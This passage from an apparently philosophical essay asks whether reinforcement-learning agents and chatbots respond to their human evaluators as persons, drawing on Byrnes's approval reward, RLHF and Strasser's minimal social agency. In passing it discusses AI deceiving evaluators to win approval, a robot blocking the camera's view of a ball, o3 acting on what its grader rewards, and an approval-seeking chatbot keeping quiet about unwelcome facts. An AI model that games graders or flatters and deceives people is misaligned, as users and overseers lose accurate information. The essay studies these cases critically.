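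He contrasts this with secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, which is different from caring about them. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and the state of the world. A behaviourist penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for being caught lying. The pleasure people take in approval isn't behaviourist, because thinking alone can trigger it. For example, you may feel pleased when you realise, an hour after a puzzling remark, that it was a compliment.

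By this definition, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent has a behaviourist reward even after the caregiver leaves, since its second network responds only to situations and actions. Byrnes expects other agents trained by reinforcement learning to lack approval reward too unless programmers deliberately build it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Language models behave to some extent as if they had it, because they imitate people who do. Researchers disagree about whether that behaviour will last as the models become more capable, and Byrnes takes no side.

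The proposal has met several objections, some from readers of his posts. One reader reports replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an agent might satisfy the drive by choosing an agreeable judge. Another reader worries that an AI with this reward would learn to fool people into approving, as the robot did when it put its hand in front of the ball. Byrnes says he has strong concerns of this kind too.

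A reader of *Social drives 2* asks how a desire for approval could have led people to start punishing one another for harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Punishing someone wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replies that people first got angry for other reasons, as when a girl misses out on pizza because her sister voted for sushi, and that onlookers then learned to treat anger as a sign of what a person cares about. He concedes that he hasn't worked out part of the mechanism, and the brain cells his theory requires are hypothetical.

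Even if the theory is right, wanting approval is different from caring about the person who gives it. Byrnes separates the two in *Social drives 1*, which lists "Sympathy Reward" alongside approval. Sznycer (2019) draws a similar distinction between shame and guilt in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*. Shame limits the damage when others learn something that lowers their opinion of you, while guilt makes you put things right when you have given too little weight to somebody's welfare. A pupil who felt only shame about writing a date she knew was wrong might be content once she was sure Mr Hale would never find out.

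### Four conditions

Nora, the gardening chatbot's evaluator, rejects an answer that recommends slug pellets because she is afraid they will poison hedgehogs. We could reasonably say that the chatbot responded to her as a person if it met four conditions.

- **It takes her feedback as addressed to it.** It treats the rejection as something Nora is telling it about its answer, and not as a change in its circumstances, like a change in the weather.
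- **It tracks her reasons.** It also stops recommending loose netting, which can trap hedgehogs, but it still suggests pellets for a closed greenhouse.
- **It values her view and not only the score.** Her objection counts for something even when the scoring takes no notice of hedgehogs.
- **It and Nora adjust to each other.** It learns to ask about wildlife, she learns to mention it, and either of them can change the other's mind.

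The backflipping robot met none of these conditions. Its policy received numbers, and the people choosing between clips were answering a question from the researchers, so the robot would have been mistaken if it had taken their choices as addressed to it.

A chatbot is better placed to respond to an evaluator as a person during a conversation. If Nora writes "Don't suggest pellets, think of the hedgehogs", the chatbot receives both her request and her reason, and its reply can depend on both. Researchers can test whether it has understood the reason by changing the circumstances, as with Irina and the foam pit.

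It is harder to find out whether a chatbot values Nora's view. An agent that keeps avoiding pellets after the score stops penalising them may care what she thinks, or it may have learned a fixed rule, like the agent that kept going to the green square. To tell which, researchers would have to change the score and her opinion separately.

| What changes | An agent that follows the score | An agent with a fixed rule | An agent that values Nora's view |
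|---|---|---|---|
| The score now favours pellets, but Nora still objects | Recommends pellets | Avoids them | Avoids them |
| Nora learns that the pellets are harmless, but the score still penalises them | Avoids them | Avoids them | Recommends pellets |

The version of o3 kept or broke its promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded, which gives some reason to expect that a model would behave like the agent that follows the score. But an agent that only wanted Nora's approval would make the same choices as one that valued her view. To tell these two apart, the researchers could give the chatbot good evidence that a remedy she is proud of, such as her beer traps, kills the beetles that eat slugs. An agent that wanted to please her would have a motive to keep quiet, while one that took her concern for wildlife seriously would tell her and listen to any answer she had.

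Mutual adjustment requires Nora to change as well. The people who taught Sophie to bake a cake changed how they gave rewards, but Sophie could not notice this or ask what they had been trying to say.

### Feedback that arrives later, from a crowd

Ordinary RLHF separates an agent's encounters with people from its learning. The chatbot talks to Nora with its weights fixed, and training changes the weights afterwards, when she isn't there. Lewis (2019) defines second-person relations as relations between individuals who are knowingly interacting with each other. If he is right, it is hard to see how the training could be part of such a relation.

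Training usually changes which answers a chatbot is likely to give without informing it that an evaluator objected, who the evaluator was, or why. This lack of information, rather than the delay, keeps the chatbot from responding to the evaluator as a person. Friends can quarrel and make up by letter over several months because someone who gets an angry letter knows who is angry and can read why. Engineers could save the evaluator's comments and show them to the chatbot the next time the two talk. It would then have something to reply to, even if its weights never changed.

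Pooling the judgments of many people raises a more serious problem. When a reward model combines the choices of hundreds of people, its score may match nobody's view, and the agent has no one to answer to. A large group isn't necessarily a problem. A pupil can appeal to an exam board, for example, because its members can discuss her case, give their reasons and admit a mistake. Contractors who have never met can't do this together, so their average verdict is not a point of view that anyone could argue with.

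A chatbot's users and its evaluators are also often different people. The conditions for responding to someone as a person are easiest to meet in conversation, where the other person is a user. A chatbot might therefore come to treat its users as people but have no such relation to the contractors whose choices shaped it. Some people both talk to a chatbot and rate its answers, but their ratings usually reach it through training, which is slower and less personal than conversation.

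### A lower bar

The philosopher Anna Strasser thinks that conditions like these demand too much. In *Social Cognition and Artificial Agents* (2018) and later work, she argues that philosophers tend to define social agency by what adult humans can do. Small children don't meet such definitions, yet nobody doubts that a toddler who helps her father tidy up is acting socially. Strasser therefore looks for minimal conditions, which an artificial agent might meet in its own way and without consciousness. Her approach also allows for joint actions in which one partner contributes much less than the other, as the toddler does.

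By this standard, a chatbot could be a modest kind of social agent. It can take turns, notice that Nora has misunderstood it, rephrase its explanation, and fit its part of a planting plan to hers. Calling it a mere tool would overlook how it resembles a partner. Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind similarly relaxes the requirements for mindreading.

Adults, however, treat toddlers as social partners partly because of what they will become. Strawson says that parents move between the two attitudes as a child grows into someone they can reason with and hold responsible. Nobody can assume that a chatbot is developing in this way. Strasser could answer that the toddler is already helping, whatever happens later, and this seems right about the helping.

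It is less convincing about blame and forgiveness. Nora and the chatbot can plan a vegetable bed together whether or not the chatbot meets all four conditions. But if it recommends the pellets again, and she finds a dead hedgehog and says "You should have told me", she is holding it to account. A minimal social agent can apologise and give better advice next time, but that doesn't show that it has wronged her or that she has anything to forgive.
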